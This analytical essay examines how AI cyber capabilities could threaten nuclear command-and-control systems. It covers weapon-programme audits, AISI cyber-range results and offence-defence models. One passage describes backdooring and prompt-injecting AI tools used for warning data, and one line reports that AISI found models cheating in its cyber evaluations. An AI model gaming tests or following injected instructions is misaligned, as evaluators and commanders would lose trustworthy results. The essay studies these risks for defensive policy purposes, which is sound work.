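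Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III, includes a new missile, new launch facilities and new command equipment. The GAO reported in July 2026 that programmers had finished about 18 percent of its code, and that more code than planned needed nuclear certification. The programme had no approved cybersecurity strategy, although it intended to update its strategy before returning to full development. Its officials said they were developing requirements for zero trust, in which a network verifies every request instead of trusting anything already inside. The lack of an approved strategy raises concern about how the programme is being run, but it does not make missiles now on alert vulnerable, because Sentinel is not due to enter service until the early 2030s.

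The B-52, which flies both nuclear and conventional missions, is a more immediate case. The Air Force is giving it new engines and a new radar, and the GAO found that both projects plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production has begun. Pentagon guidance at the time recommended running them during development, since late testing leaves less time and money to fix problems. The radar office argued that its approach balances the risks because some fighters already use the radar. Familiar hardware does reduce the chance of ordinary failures, but it is little evidence that engineers have connected the radar securely to a 1950s aircraft.

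Lin points out that the old command system has not failed catastrophically, while any replacement would start without a track record. He recommends running both for several years until the new one has a track record too, and accepts that this would require more people and money. He also asks designers to limit new functions, which would help keep the attack surface small.

### AI tools as something else to attack

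Senior American officers have said they want AI to help sort warning data and speed up planning, with people still making the decisions. Adding such tools to NC3 would introduce weaknesses that ordinary programs do not have. An attacker could tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern. Carefully altered inputs could make an image or signal classifier produce the wrong label. A language model that summarises reports may follow instructions that an adversary has hidden in one of them. Inspectors cannot check a model for tampering by reading it as they might read source code, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers.

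These attacks mainly threaten the warning and decision steps. They could inject a false warning or hide a real one, and even the possibility of such an attack could create doubt. They could directly block an order only if the model controlled communications or launch equipment.

How the tool fits into the system matters at least as much as the model. If one model combines the infrared and radar data and gives officers a single conclusion, an attacker who corrupts the model defeats the cross-check between the two. A model that only flags items for analysts is much less dangerous if they can still see the raw infrared and radar data separately, though tired analysts under time pressure may stop looking at it.

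### What classification hides

Auditors can report publicly that a programme lacks a strategy or has postponed a test, but a list of exploitable flaws would be secret, and so would proof that none had been found. The GAO put its detailed account of Sentinel's cost overrun in a restricted report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has since carried out the end-to-end assessments that the Defense Science Board wanted, or what they found. Public evidence therefore supports the weak form of premise 1 for the United States, that reachable flaws probably exist somewhere in the nuclear enterprise, but does not show that any of them would let an attacker block retaliation.

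There is much less public evidence about other countries. The Defense Science Board remarked that rivals and allies could not be confident in their critical computer systems either, but this was a general statement about information technology, not a finding about any country's nuclear command. Russia and China publish nothing comparable to the GAO's reviews, and the absence of such reports is consistent with either excellent or terrible security.

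A country with a few dozen weapons and one or two ways of sending orders to them has less software to attack, but fewer backups if an attack succeeds. A state that moves its warheads out of storage only in a crisis may depend more on roads, guards and telephones than on launch software. Outsiders cannot tell whether a small arsenal is more or less exposed to hackers without knowing how the country stores, moves and controls its weapons.

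## What AI systems can do in cyber operations, and how far the tests carry over

Premise 2 is that AI can find and exploit flaws in nuclear systems. Nobody has published a test of AI against a real nuclear command network, and a government that ran one would surely keep the results secret. The public evidence comes from companies that used their models to search ordinary software for flaws, and from evaluators who let models attack simulated company networks. Both kinds of result improved very quickly during 2026, but how much they support premise 2 depends on how closely a nuclear network resembles the test targets.

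### Finding flaws and writing exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years before its developers fixed it. According to Anthropic, an attacker could use this flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

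An intruder who can only crash a machine, not take it over, cannot read its files or forge its messages, and the operators will probably notice. But a crash might be enough to keep an order from passing through a communications relay for a few minutes, if the order has no other path. The flaw survived in OpenBSD for 27 years, even though the system's developers are unusually careful about security and anyone can read their code. Long service without trouble is therefore weak evidence that old nuclear software, which far fewer people have examined, has no flaws.

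The most widely repeated figure about Mythos is 72.4 percent, and people often misdescribe it. For example, jnord's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits* refers to a browser sandbox, which keeps a web page's code from touching the rest of the computer, but Anthropic's test did not include one. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 categories of crash that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found in Firefox 147. Mythos worked on a stand-alone copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, and had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory.

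*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos produced working exploits in 181 of 250 trials (72.4 percent), with five trials for each category. It gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits in two of 250 trials (0.8 percent). The 72.4 percent figure is the share of trials in which Mythos turned a known crash into control of one component that lacked its usual defences. It does not measure how likely Mythos is to break into a browser, let alone a network.

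In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were more worried by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine these into a complete attack. Exploit primitives are small, dependable abilities, such as reading a chosen piece of memory. Real attacks usually need several, because modern software has more than one layer of protection.

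These are a company's claims about its own product, but outside tests support the part about writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a benchmark from real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and scored models on five tiers, the highest of which was running any command on the target. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos, with occasional human hints, came far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but cost much more. Most of this evidence concerns exploiting known flaws, so the claim about discovering new ones depends more on Anthropic's word and on the patches developers have since issued.

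### From single flaws to whole networks

An intrusion takes many steps, and a model that is good at each one may still fail to complete the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests new models before release, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

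AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

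| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

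Ten attempts is a small sample. By a standard statistical estimate, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 percent, and 6 in 10 with a rate of about 31 to 83 percent. Because these intervals overlap, the rise from 3 to 6 is weaker evidence of improvement than the newer version's success on a cyber range that the older one had failed to solve.

Both of these early ranges were easier than a real target. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The attack also began after the intruder had gained access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks from the inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

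AISI also runs a larger set of separate tasks, such as working out how a program operates or breaking into a web application, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

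2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. A separate study by Lyptus Research used ten professional security experts and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

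AISI's tasks are no longer long enough to measure Mythos's time horizon. The longest takes a human 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task. The time horizon also measures only the length of a task, which is one kind of difficulty. A model that can do a week of human work on familiar software may still fail at an hour's work on an unfamiliar military radio, so nobody can use the trend to predict when AI could break into a nuclear command system.

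### Zero Energy and OpenAI's Critical level

AISI built harder ranges to keep up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the first results from the hardest one on 1 December. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the designers planted no route to the goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separately administered parts (corporate, management and research), signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

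Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which can often be used in place of the password on a Windows network. The models received this goal and no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The figure of about five hours in several headlines was for its fastest run.

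AISI was surprised because it had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Four weeks earlier, NCSC head Richard Horne had said that the danger came from AI exploiting long-tolerated weaknesses at a new scale, and that AI had not invented new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Zero Energy suggests that it may soon do so.

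The range was still easier than its designers intended. A mistake in a router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected machines directly. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the newest patches, the simulated company had no human security team, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

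The router mistake makes the result weaker evidence of how AI systems perform against strong defences. But people who spent five months building a secure network, with expert reviewers, missed the mistake, and the builders of a real network could do the same. Some successes in tests of this kind may also come from shortcuts that exist only in the test, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

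The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could help a model, and a state could easily provide all three. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

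In September 2026, before these tests, OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" cyber level of its own scheme for deciding what precautions a model needs. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the level indicates a model can independently develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets, and that AISI's researchers thought their findings supported the classification for both Astra models. "Protected targets" covers both a well-run company and a missile field, but Zero Energy is evidence only about the company.

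AI agents also entered real organisations' systems without authorisation in 2026 (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*), so these abilities do work outside simulations.

A company's safeguards will probably not keep such abilities from a nuclear-armed state for long. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

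### Public code and secret systems

Anthropic's headline results came from software with public source code, including OpenBSD and Firefox. The models' training data probably included much of this code and years of discussion about its past flaws, and an attacker can test exploits on a private copy. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the security company XBOW confirmed that Mythos is strong at analysing source code. A nuclear launch network, by contrast, may run secret software on unusual hardware, with message formats that no public manual describes.

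Zero Energy makes this difference less reassuring than it was in April. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, yet the Astra models made progress by studying its network protocols and internal workings. Windows is a special case, however, because security researchers have written about attacking it for decades. A model facing an unfamiliar message format from the 1980s would have much less information to draw on and would have to work out much more itself.

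Stolen program files could narrow the gap. AISI's short tasks include reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program works, and current models would probably be useful for this even if the program were old and unusual. Past thefts from the Pentagon and its contractors are therefore more worrying than they seemed at the time. Without a copy of the program, an attacker has to reach the live system and can learn only from how it responds.

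Cooling Tower is the test most like an attack on launch equipment, because it involves computers that operate physical machinery. One model solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, starting with access to an undefended network. The result is a reason to take attacks on control equipment seriously, but it is weak evidence of how well models would do against equipment built for one military purpose and never sold to anyone else.

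### Isolated networks

The two early AISI ranges began after the attacker had gained access. In Zero Energy, the models had a working connection to the network from the start, and the router mistake let them get further in. AISI plans to give the next version two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Getting into a nuclear system with no outside connection may be the hardest part of an operation, and none of these tests measured it.

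Isolation also breaks the cycle of experiment and correction that made the Astra results striking. A model like Astra runs on large servers, sends commands to the target, reads the results and tries again. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An air gap cuts the target off from those servers. An attacker could send in a program with its decisions already made, as Stuxnet's designers did, but the program could not form a new hypothesis when something unexpected happened. The attacker could also smuggle in a model small enough to run on the computers inside, but it would be slower, weaker and easier to notice. AISI's tests cover neither method.

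A state could use human spies to gain access and a model to do the work that follows. Intelligence services already recruit insiders and tamper with equipment, and Horne said in November that Russia was making sustained attempts to penetrate British military networks. Moscow has repeatedly denied accusations of this kind. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, which is the more relevant question when the attacker is a rival nuclear state. Experienced military hackers using Astra might do considerably better than Astra alone, or only slightly better if the obstacle is the air gap.

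This objection is much weaker for the parts of the nuclear enterprise that are not isolated, such as contractors' offices and some of the ordinary military networks that feed into NC3.

### Staying hidden

A run on Zero Energy ended when the model recovered a password, but an attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would have barely started by then. The attacker would have to keep access for months or years, through patches, password changes and new equipment, and then use it at a chosen hour to cut every path to the surviving forces. None of AISI's ranges tests whether a model can do this.

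The tests also leave out the defenders who would be looking for an intruder. Haigh said the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thinks such attacks would be detectable, although that helps only if the defenders react in time. Nuclear networks presumably have better monitoring than most companies, but military monitoring can fail too, as it did when staff noticed the Pentagon's own testers and did nothing.

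Detection changes the value of repeated attempts. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, somebody who can try ten times without consequences has a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Now suppose that p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that the defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

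With p at 30 percent and q at 50 percent, this comes to about 46 percent, however many times the attacker is willing to try. The formula favors the attacker because it assumes that nobody notices a successful attempt. Astra rarely fails on Zero Energy, so its failed attempts would matter less than how much detectable activity it produces during a successful attack, which typically lasts 15 hours or more. AISI has not tested how well human defenders would detect that activity. The test models could also crash a service and try again, an option that an attacker on a live nuclear network would not have.

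### Which abilities plausibly transfer

The evidence is strongest for the outer parts of the nuclear enterprise, such as suppliers, laboratories and planning offices, which use commercial software and Windows networks much like the test targets. AI could plausibly find new flaws in these systems, write the exploits and move from one machine to the next with little human help. An attacker could use this to steal designs, corrupt planning data or reach a maintenance laptop. For these systems, premise 2 is probably already true.

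It is less certain how far the tests carry over to ground stations and other computers that process warning data. Some of them probably run fairly ordinary software, but the public does not know how well their operators have separated them from other networks or how closely they monitor them. AI's skill with closed software would probably carry over if an attacker obtained both a copy of the software and a way into the system.

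The abilities that matter most for attacking the links and launch equipment that carry a retaliation order are untested. They include crossing an air gap, adapting without a connection to outside servers, understanding equipment that exists nowhere else, hiding from alert defenders for years and disabling many separate paths at once. It is a guess to claim either that current AI could block a nuclear power's retaliation or that AI will never be able to. AISI's experience is a reason for caution about the second claim, since Zero Energy did not hold for the year its designers expected.

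Modernization will probably make real nuclear systems more like the ones on which AI already does well. The new Sentinel missile should stay in service for decades, so most of the AI systems that might attack it do not exist yet.

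## The technical reply: AI helps defenders find and fix flaws first

The technical reply is that a nuclear power can use AI to repair its own software before a rival finds the flaws. Most public versions of the argument concern ordinary software. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reported that Anthropic's Mythos model helped Mozilla find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. It also quoted Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." A nuclear command network is more isolated than a browser, which helps its owner, but the owner takes far longer to make changes.

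### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more. Scholars of war first used the idea to judge how likely states were to attack one another, since attacking is less tempting when defending is easy. By an old rule of thumb, an invading army needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many people believe that hacking instead favours the attacker, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

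*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and considers how AI might change each. Lohn found no single answer and calls his assessments preliminary. The arguments concern cyber conflict in general, and the last column of this table applies some of them to a nuclear command network.

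| Argument in Lohn's lists | Favours | In a nuclear command network |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders shape the network | Defender | Strong, because the owner can refuse functions and connections |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defender | Strong if someone acts on the alarms |
| Offence risks escalation | Defender | Stronger than usual, because discovery could start a crisis |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attacker | Weak, because the attack has to coincide with a missile strike |
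| Targets are easy to find | Attacker | Weak for isolated equipment, stronger for contractors |
| Defence requires reliability | Attacker | Very strong, because the network must always be ready |
| Defence has more bureaucracy | Attacker | Very strong, because secrecy and certification slow every change |

The arguments that most favour attackers here concern how quickly a nuclear organisation can act on what its AI finds, and have little to do with how capable anyone's AI is.

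### Searching first, with the source code

The owner of a program can read the source code, the design documents and the records of earlier tests, and can run the program on the right hardware. Someone who steals the finished program has to work out much of this. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, whereas an intruder already inside the network risks detection by scanning it on the victim's machines or sending it elsewhere.

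The owner can also search for flaws before anyone depends on the system. Mozilla's result shows how much a better tool can help. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Firefox 148, so the count rose about twelvefold in two versions of the browser. Anthropic gave Mythos to only a handful of large software companies, so they could look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. The new Sentinel missile offers a similar opportunity because programmers have not finished most of its code. Searching that code with AI now would cost far less than repairing it once the missiles are in their silos.

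But most of the network that would carry a launch order today is already in service. Its owners may have lost some of the source code, or never received it from suppliers. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell says that older operational systems can be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls. He was talking about businesses, but the description fits equipment from the 1970s at least as well. AI may help by explaining programs that few living engineers understand. Lohn notes that it already explains both source code and compiled programs.

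A search before deployment also finds only the flaws that AI can detect at the time, and Sentinel should outlast today's models by decades. Its owner therefore has to repeat the search with each new generation of AI, when the system is hard to change.

Secrecy also hampers defenders, because the most capable models usually run in commercial datacentres, where nobody may send the source code of a launch system. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many critical defence needs, mainly because it lacked the computing infrastructure and a quick way to buy and approve the models. They contrasted this with China, where AI companies work closely with the military. Lohn adds that an attacker can load an AI tool onto a classified network without the approvals a defender would need.

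The owner might therefore have the source code but only an outdated model to check it with, while a thief who has only the finished program can use the best model available. Open-weight models reduce this problem because an agency can run them on its own isolated computers. The best of them are only months behind closed models, so the delay may come mostly from the approval process.

### Repairing a flaw once for every copy

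One patch can remove a flaw from every machine that runs the same program, including machines where an attacker had already prepared to use it. Defenders benefit only if somebody can write good patches quickly, and AI can now do some of that work. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that repair software without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. Planted flaws are easier to score than real ones, because the organisers know what a correct repair looks like.

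Software makers also issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned in June 2026 that AI could transform cyber operations within months. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September. That is mildly encouraging, but attackers who plan to use a flaw in a future crisis would stay quiet until then. According to Just Security, finding and exploiting flaws has historically outpaced patching.

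Nuclear systems are hard to repair safely, because a faulty repair can cause the same failure as an attack. Lohn recalls a 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers and grounded airlines. An equally bad update to a launch control centre could keep a valid order from reaching its missiles, so engineers must test and certify each change before installing it.

A simple race shows how much this delay matters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a Stackelberg model, in which one side commits itself first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Each side takes a random time to find a given flaw, and more effort shortens the average. If the attacker finds it at rate λ and the defender at rate m, the chance that the defender finds it first is

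m / (m + λ)

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker would need six months on average and the defender two. The defender then finds the flaw first 75 percent of the time. But the flaw stays open until engineers install the repair. If that takes a further time T, the chance that they finish before the attacker finds the flaw is

e^(−λT) × m / (m + λ)

The defender's chance of fixing the flaw before the attacker finds it is about 63 percent if the repair takes a month and about 10 percent if it takes a year. An AI that finds the flaw instantly would raise the second figure only to about 14 percent. For a system in service, quicker certification may therefore help more than a better model. For a system still in development, the delay matters much less, provided that no attacker has a copy to search.

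AI could shorten T as well. Lohn expects defenders to gain most from AI that makes them more confident in new fixes or helps install them. Engineers can also block the route to a flaw before they repair it, for example by switching off a function that nobody needs. Hardware flaws are worse, because a software update may not remove them.

### Watching the network, and the British warning

Defenders who miss a flaw can still catch the intruder who uses it. They can record activity on their own network and analyse the records with as much computing power as they can afford to install. An intruder has to work with small programs or send data out, either of which can reveal them. AI could also search records that human analysts now discard because there are too many.

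The race model has a separate rate for repairs after a break-in. If defenders discover and expel intruders at a constant rate μ, the chance that an intruder still has access after time t is

e^(−μt)

If intruders last three months on average, only about 2 percent would still have access after a year. An attacker who wants to be ready for a crisis at an unknown date would have to break in repeatedly. But this estimate assumes that intruders lose access at a constant rate, which overstates the defender's success. An intruder who has stayed hidden for six months is probably better at hiding than most, or is somewhere nobody looks.

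In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, warned that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. As Martin reports, he argued that attackers' work suits automation because an exploit either works or it does not, while defensive work often has no such clear signal. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so an AI that blocks the wrong connection can cause the disruption it should prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep pace.

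His argument applies mainly to defensive action on working networks, and much less to searching code, where defenders can use the attackers' methods and get the same clear results. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC makes the same distinction, noting that organisations can test applications before they go live and hand any flaws to the developers.

The warning about live systems applies more strongly to nuclear networks than to companies. If a defensive program wrongly cuts off a relay station, it blocks retaliation by the forces that depend on that station, which is what an attacker would want. Commanders will therefore want a person to approve such actions, but an AI attacker may move faster than that person can. However, unusual behaviour is probably easier to spot on a nuclear network because its traffic should be more regular than a company's, though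 no outsider has the data to check this.

Chismon's colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in April 2026 that tools like Mythos could be a net positive for security with proper safeguards. By November he was warning of a real prospect of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, The Straits Times reported. Both statements could be true if attackers benefit sooner than defenders.

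### Choosing dissimilar systems

Identical equipment is easy to repair, but one flaw affects every copy. A defender can avoid this by having two teams build the same function on different chips and with different software, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one system has to start again on the other.

Writing a second version of the same software used to be expensive, and AI that writes and tests code should make it cheaper. Lohn suggests that defenders could use AI to vary their designs deliberately, which is difficult to do across many human developers. He also warns that if one AI system writes a large share of the world's code, it may repeat the same mistake more consistently than thousands of programmers would. Two launch systems written by the same model might look different but share a flaw. A second system also doubles the code that engineers must search and certify.

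Generous and colleagues extend the idea beyond software. Because they have doubts about protecting present weapons, they think it is safer to prepare a broad range of ways to retaliate. They write that the United States has developed options it never deployed, and that these do not share the current forces' weaknesses. They acknowledge that preparing such options could start a destabilizing arms race. It would also leave rivals unsure what they would have to defeat, which may help deterrence but hurt arms control.

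### How many flaws would remain

The reply does not require a perfect defence, but it does require a very good one. A worked example with invented numbers shows how good. Suppose that a network contains 20 flaws, that an attacker finds each with probability 0.5, and that the defender independently fixes 90 percent of them first. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender has not fixed it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore 20 × 0.05, or one. The chance of at least one is

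1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 64 percent

If the defender fixes 99 percent of the flaws, the probability for each flaw falls to 0.005 and the chance of at least one falls to about 10 percent. Fixing 90 percent leaves the attacker with better than even odds. The number of flaws matters just as much. With 200 flaws instead of 20, a defender who fixes 99 percent still faces a 63 percent chance that at least one usable flaw remains. Designers try to keep launch systems small for this reason.

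An attacker who finds a usable flaw may still have to get through several layers of protection. If there are three separate layers, each with 20 flaws and a 64 percent chance of an opening, the chance of an opening in all three is about 26 percent. If the defender fixes 99 percent of the flaws in each layer, that chance falls below 0.1 percent. Repair and layered protection therefore strengthen each other.

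All of these results assume independence in two senses. The first is that the defender's chance of fixing a flaw does not depend on whether the attacker can find it. Lohn contrasts two cases. In one, attacker and defender draw weaknesses at random from a pool. A superior defender may deal with a million likely weaknesses while an inferior attacker finds only a thousand, but the attacker succeeds if just one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. In the other, the superior AI finds everything the inferior one finds and more, so the inferior attacker has no flaws left to exploit. Two sides with similar models would probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender if it searches first.

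Dependence can also hurt the defender. The 10 percent of flaws that it leaves unfixed may lie in old equipment that operators are afraid to modify, and an attacker who knows this will search there. In the example, the defender leaves two flaws on average, and the average number the attacker can use ranges from zero, if it can never find them, to two, if it always does.

The other assumption is that the defender's failures are unrelated to one another. Suppose instead that the defender's AI fixes all 20 flaws nine times out of ten, and otherwise fixes none because it cannot cope with that type of software. The defender still fixes 90 percent of flaws on average, and the expected number of usable flaws is still one. But the chance of at least one usable flaw drops from 64 percent to about 10 percent, and in that 10 percent of cases the attacker has around ten flaws to choose from. A military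 planner would want to know which situation applies, but cannot tell from the average repair rate.

### Why attackers may benefit first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides invest more. They used contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning, in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In both models, growing investment favours offence while investment is low and defence once it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. This matters here because AI may in effect scale up the searches for flaws that people already do.

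The example of the 20 flaws shows why. For illustration, we can again assume that both sides search equally hard, so each finds the same share of the flaws and the defender fixes those it finds.

| Share each side finds | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5.0 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

When both sides search a little, the defender has rarely found the same flaw as the attacker. As both search more, the attacker finds flaws faster than the defender can eliminate them. The attacker runs out of flaws only when the defender's search is nearly complete. The middle of the table shows a window of vulnerability, a period in which one side's new capability outruns the other's ability to adapt. At the bottom of the table, the defender is much safer than when nobody had AI.

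Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted a similar course for the British economy in October 2025. According to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, he feared that AI would reveal more flaws than organisations could sort and respond to. He expected a painful correction, followed by a far better situation.

The optimistic half of the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if the attacker spends something and the defender spends nothing, the attacker gains regardless of what the theory predicts. Nuclear powers have better reasons to spend than most companies, but late and missing security tests in American weapon programmes show that these reasons do not guarantee they will.

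The theory also depends on a limited supply of flaws. Lohn writes that the supply is probably finite, but that people have been discovering flaws at a rate consistent with an infinite one. If every search turns up as many new flaws as the last, the defender never reaches the bottom row. Launch software has a better chance than a browser of reaching it, because it does fewer things and changes less often. Modernization lowers that chance by adding functions, and each patch can introduce a new flaw.

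Better design could remove the flaws without a search. A memory-safe programming language prevents a program from writing outside the space it has set aside, so an overlong message cannot spill into neighbouring memory. For some small programs, engineers can go further and prove mathematically that the code does only what its specification allows. Lohn thinks that extending such proofs widely might need AI designers that surpass human experts, or very large numbers that match them. A proof still depends on the specification being right, and it doesn't protect against a bribed technician.

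### States without strong AI

Nuclear powers will not all reach the last row of the table at the same time. In ChinaTalk's April 2026 interview *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, described success in cyberspace as a race between attackers who know about a flaw and defenders who must identify it, fix it and distribute the fix. If only the attacker has the tool and the defender does not know about the flaw, he said, "it's pretty open season". Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said in the same interview that a state with such a tool would probably use it to establish a quiet, lasting presence in its targets.

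A nuclear state with weak AI still benefits when Mozilla or Microsoft repairs a flaw, because every country that uses the software can install the patch. But nobody else will patch the state's own launch software, and it may not want to show that code to an ally. It could search the code with an open-weight model, which costs little compared with a nuclear arsenal, but the model would be some months behind the best ones, and the state would need engineers who can use the results. If it cannot search its own software well, its best defence is to keep that software simple and rely on couriers, telephones and guards as much as possible.

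The technical reply is therefore much more convincing when the United States faces China than when a small nuclear power faces either of them. A stronger rival might also be most tempted to launch a disarming strike against a small nuclear power, since a small arsenal is easier to destroy.

### How AI already helps to defend NC3

The Pentagon has begun to use AI for NC3 cybersecurity. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says this work continues, although nuclear uses of AI have lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Public accounts do not explain which tools the Pentagon uses or how well they work. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a defence system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend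 nation*.

AISI and the NCSC's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems and improving threat detection among the ways defenders can use AI. In a nuclear network, this could mean searching a program for flaws before certification, comparing an installed program with the approved version, and looking for unusual commands in a launch control centre's records. An AI can do all of this by reporting to a person, without any power to change the network.

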